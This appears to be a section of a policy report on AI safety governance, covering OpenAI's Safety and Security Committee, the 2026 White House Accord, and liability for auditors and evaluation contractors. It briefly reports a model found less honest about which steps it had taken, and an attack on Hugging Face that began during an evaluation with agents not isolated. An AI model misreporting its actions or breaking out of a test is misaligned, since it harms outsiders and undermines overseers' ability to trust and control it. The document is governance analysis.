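OpenAI has gone further than most groups in placing safety authority above the company that builds the models. In September 2024, it made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee that, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The attorneys general of California and Delaware later made the committee a condition of allowing OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

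Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, not to OpenAI Group. The committee can require OpenAI Group to take measures against a risk, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The company therefore can't defeat an order by showing that it followed its framework. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group must also give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions.

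The agreement is less clear about work before release. The committee oversees safety practices in the development and deployment of models, and its approval right may well extend to training runs and tests. But the only order the agreement expressly describes is one to halt a release. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". The contract itself is not public either. This matters because the attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation, when there was no release to halt.

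The committee's authority covers the Foundation and the affiliates it controls, including OpenAI Group. It extends to Microsoft, outside data centres and independent evaluators only through OpenAI's contracts with them. The Attorney General can take disputes about the agreement to a court in San Francisco. A member of the public harmed by a model probably couldn't sue under it, because its terms apply only to the parties.

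Several conditions protect the committee's independence. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on OpenAI Group's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same regular information as its directors. The Foundation must notify the California Attorney General before any material change to the committee's authority and give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. Delaware required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, not serve on OpenAI Group's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

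The Foundation met that condition on 9 September 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, notes that this left only two of the Foundation's 11 directors outside the company's board. The other nine have to oversee decisions they may have helped make.

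### What the committee has done

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Better evidence appeared in 2026, when Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, that the committee had twice formally requested model delays. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more information, and that the company had not resisted. This is sworn testimony, though from the committee's own chair, and the public doesn't know which models he meant or what worried the committee.

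Much less is known about the committee's part in the year's most serious events. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but nobody outside has established whether the committee knew about earlier failures to isolate agents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in certain training and a longer hold on some larger runs, which ended for the largest on 28 August, but does not mention the committee. When OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that the reason was that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which steps it had taken, according to Mother Jones. The company's managers may have made all these decisions themselves, or the committee may have pressed for them in private.

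Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. Its members are part-time directors, so they may depend on the company's managers for most of what they know, as BP's board did. The Foundation could change this, because OpenAI Group must supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement between the two. Even one full-time investigator who could read incident logs without asking a manager would help the committee learn of problems before the press reported them.

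The California agreement doesn't make the Foundation compensate victims of OpenAI Group's accidents. Most of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI Group, which Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026. A disaster serious enough to bankrupt the company would therefore destroy most of that wealth too, much as a bank's collapse can ruin a parent that owns little else.

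In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wrote that people should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and he did not ask them to rely on the committee.

### The White House Accord's committees

In September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board. The committee is to receive the auditors' reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

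This commitment covers more developers than the OpenAI agreement but gives their committees less definite power. The terms IANS describes include no express right to stop a release, and no attorney general can go to court if a committee does nothing. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary.

It is also unclear which board in a corporate group should have the committee. The Accord makes "every company" responsible for "developing its own technology safely", but Google belongs to Alphabet, and xAI became part of SpaceX's group, so the committee could sit at the developer or at its parent. In the hypothetical group, a committee of Lab's board couldn't order Cloud to tighten its security, and Parent could replace the committee's members. A committee of Parent's board could give Cloud that order. Its members should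 not work for any of the four companies, and it should be able to stop training and testing as well as release.

### The auditor and the evaluation contractor

An auditor should answer for careless work, but not for everything that goes wrong at a company it has audited. If Lab claims that only 12 people can copy the weights, and the auditor confirms this without looking at Cloud's access records, the auditor has failed. If Cloud's managers forged the records skilfully, they are mainly to blame. Responsibility should also depend on the level of assurance the auditor promised, since an auditor that sold a two-week review did not claim it could detect forgery.

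Access affects this judgement too. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose any refusal by OpenAI to confirm.

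It is fairer to hold an assessor responsible if it has the right to disclose these limits. Assessors need that right. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share from an earlier pilot, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. An assessor that accepts such restrictions should answer for misleading readers if it publishes an unqualified conclusion, but not if it clearly describes what it couldn't check.

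Brundage and colleagues list clear liability rules and credible oversight of auditors among the things frontier auditing still needs. Unlimited liability would probably drive away small non-profit assessors, who could never pay $1 billion. The federal bill's near-total immunity for verification organisations goes too far the other way. A reasonable compromise would make careless auditors liable for up to a multiple of their fee. At ten times a $1 million fee, the auditor would owe at most $10 million, or 1% of the damage. The victims would still need Lab, Parent or an insurer to cover the rest, but the auditor would have a good reason to visit Cloud.

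An evaluation contractor's job differs from an auditor's because the contractor may operate a dangerous model, and an evaluation can harm outsiders, as in the 2026 test incidents. If the contractor runs the test on its own machines, it should be responsible for isolating them. Lab should have to tell the contractor what the model can do and which safeguards Lab has switched off. The contract should name the person who checks the internet connection and the person who can stop the test at any hour.

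Lab and Parent should remain financially responsible to victims even when the contractor made the mistake. Otherwise Lab could send its most dangerous tests to a small firm with almost no assets, and victims would again go uncompensated. Lab could still recover money from a careless contractor.

### Dividing the duties

The division of responsibility in the last row of the table best fits the tests above. It leaves each control with the people who operate it, gives Parent a reason to watch them, and provides more money than Lab has. It also requires Cloud, Products and the contractor to tell Lab about incidents quickly so that Lab can report them.

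| Position | Operating duty | Oversight duty | Reporting duty | Financial backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trainer answers | Lab | Lab's board | Lab | Lab and its insurer |
| The parent answers | Lab, Cloud and Products, each for its own work | Parent's board | Parent, using information from the subsidiaries | Parent |
| Trainer and parent answer jointly | Lab, under rules agreed with Parent | Both boards | Lab, or Parent if Lab fails to report | Lab and Parent, each liable for the whole loss |
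| The deployer answers | Products, with promises from Lab by contract | Products' board | Products | Products and its insurer |
| Named officers answer | One manager at each subsidiary | One director of Parent | A named manager at Lab | The companies and their insurers, because officers can't pay |
| Divided responsibility | Whichever company or contractor runs the control | An independent committee of Parent's board, with power to stop work | Lab to the authorities; Cloud, Products and the contractor to Lab | Lab and compulsory insurance first, then Parent for any unpaid damage |
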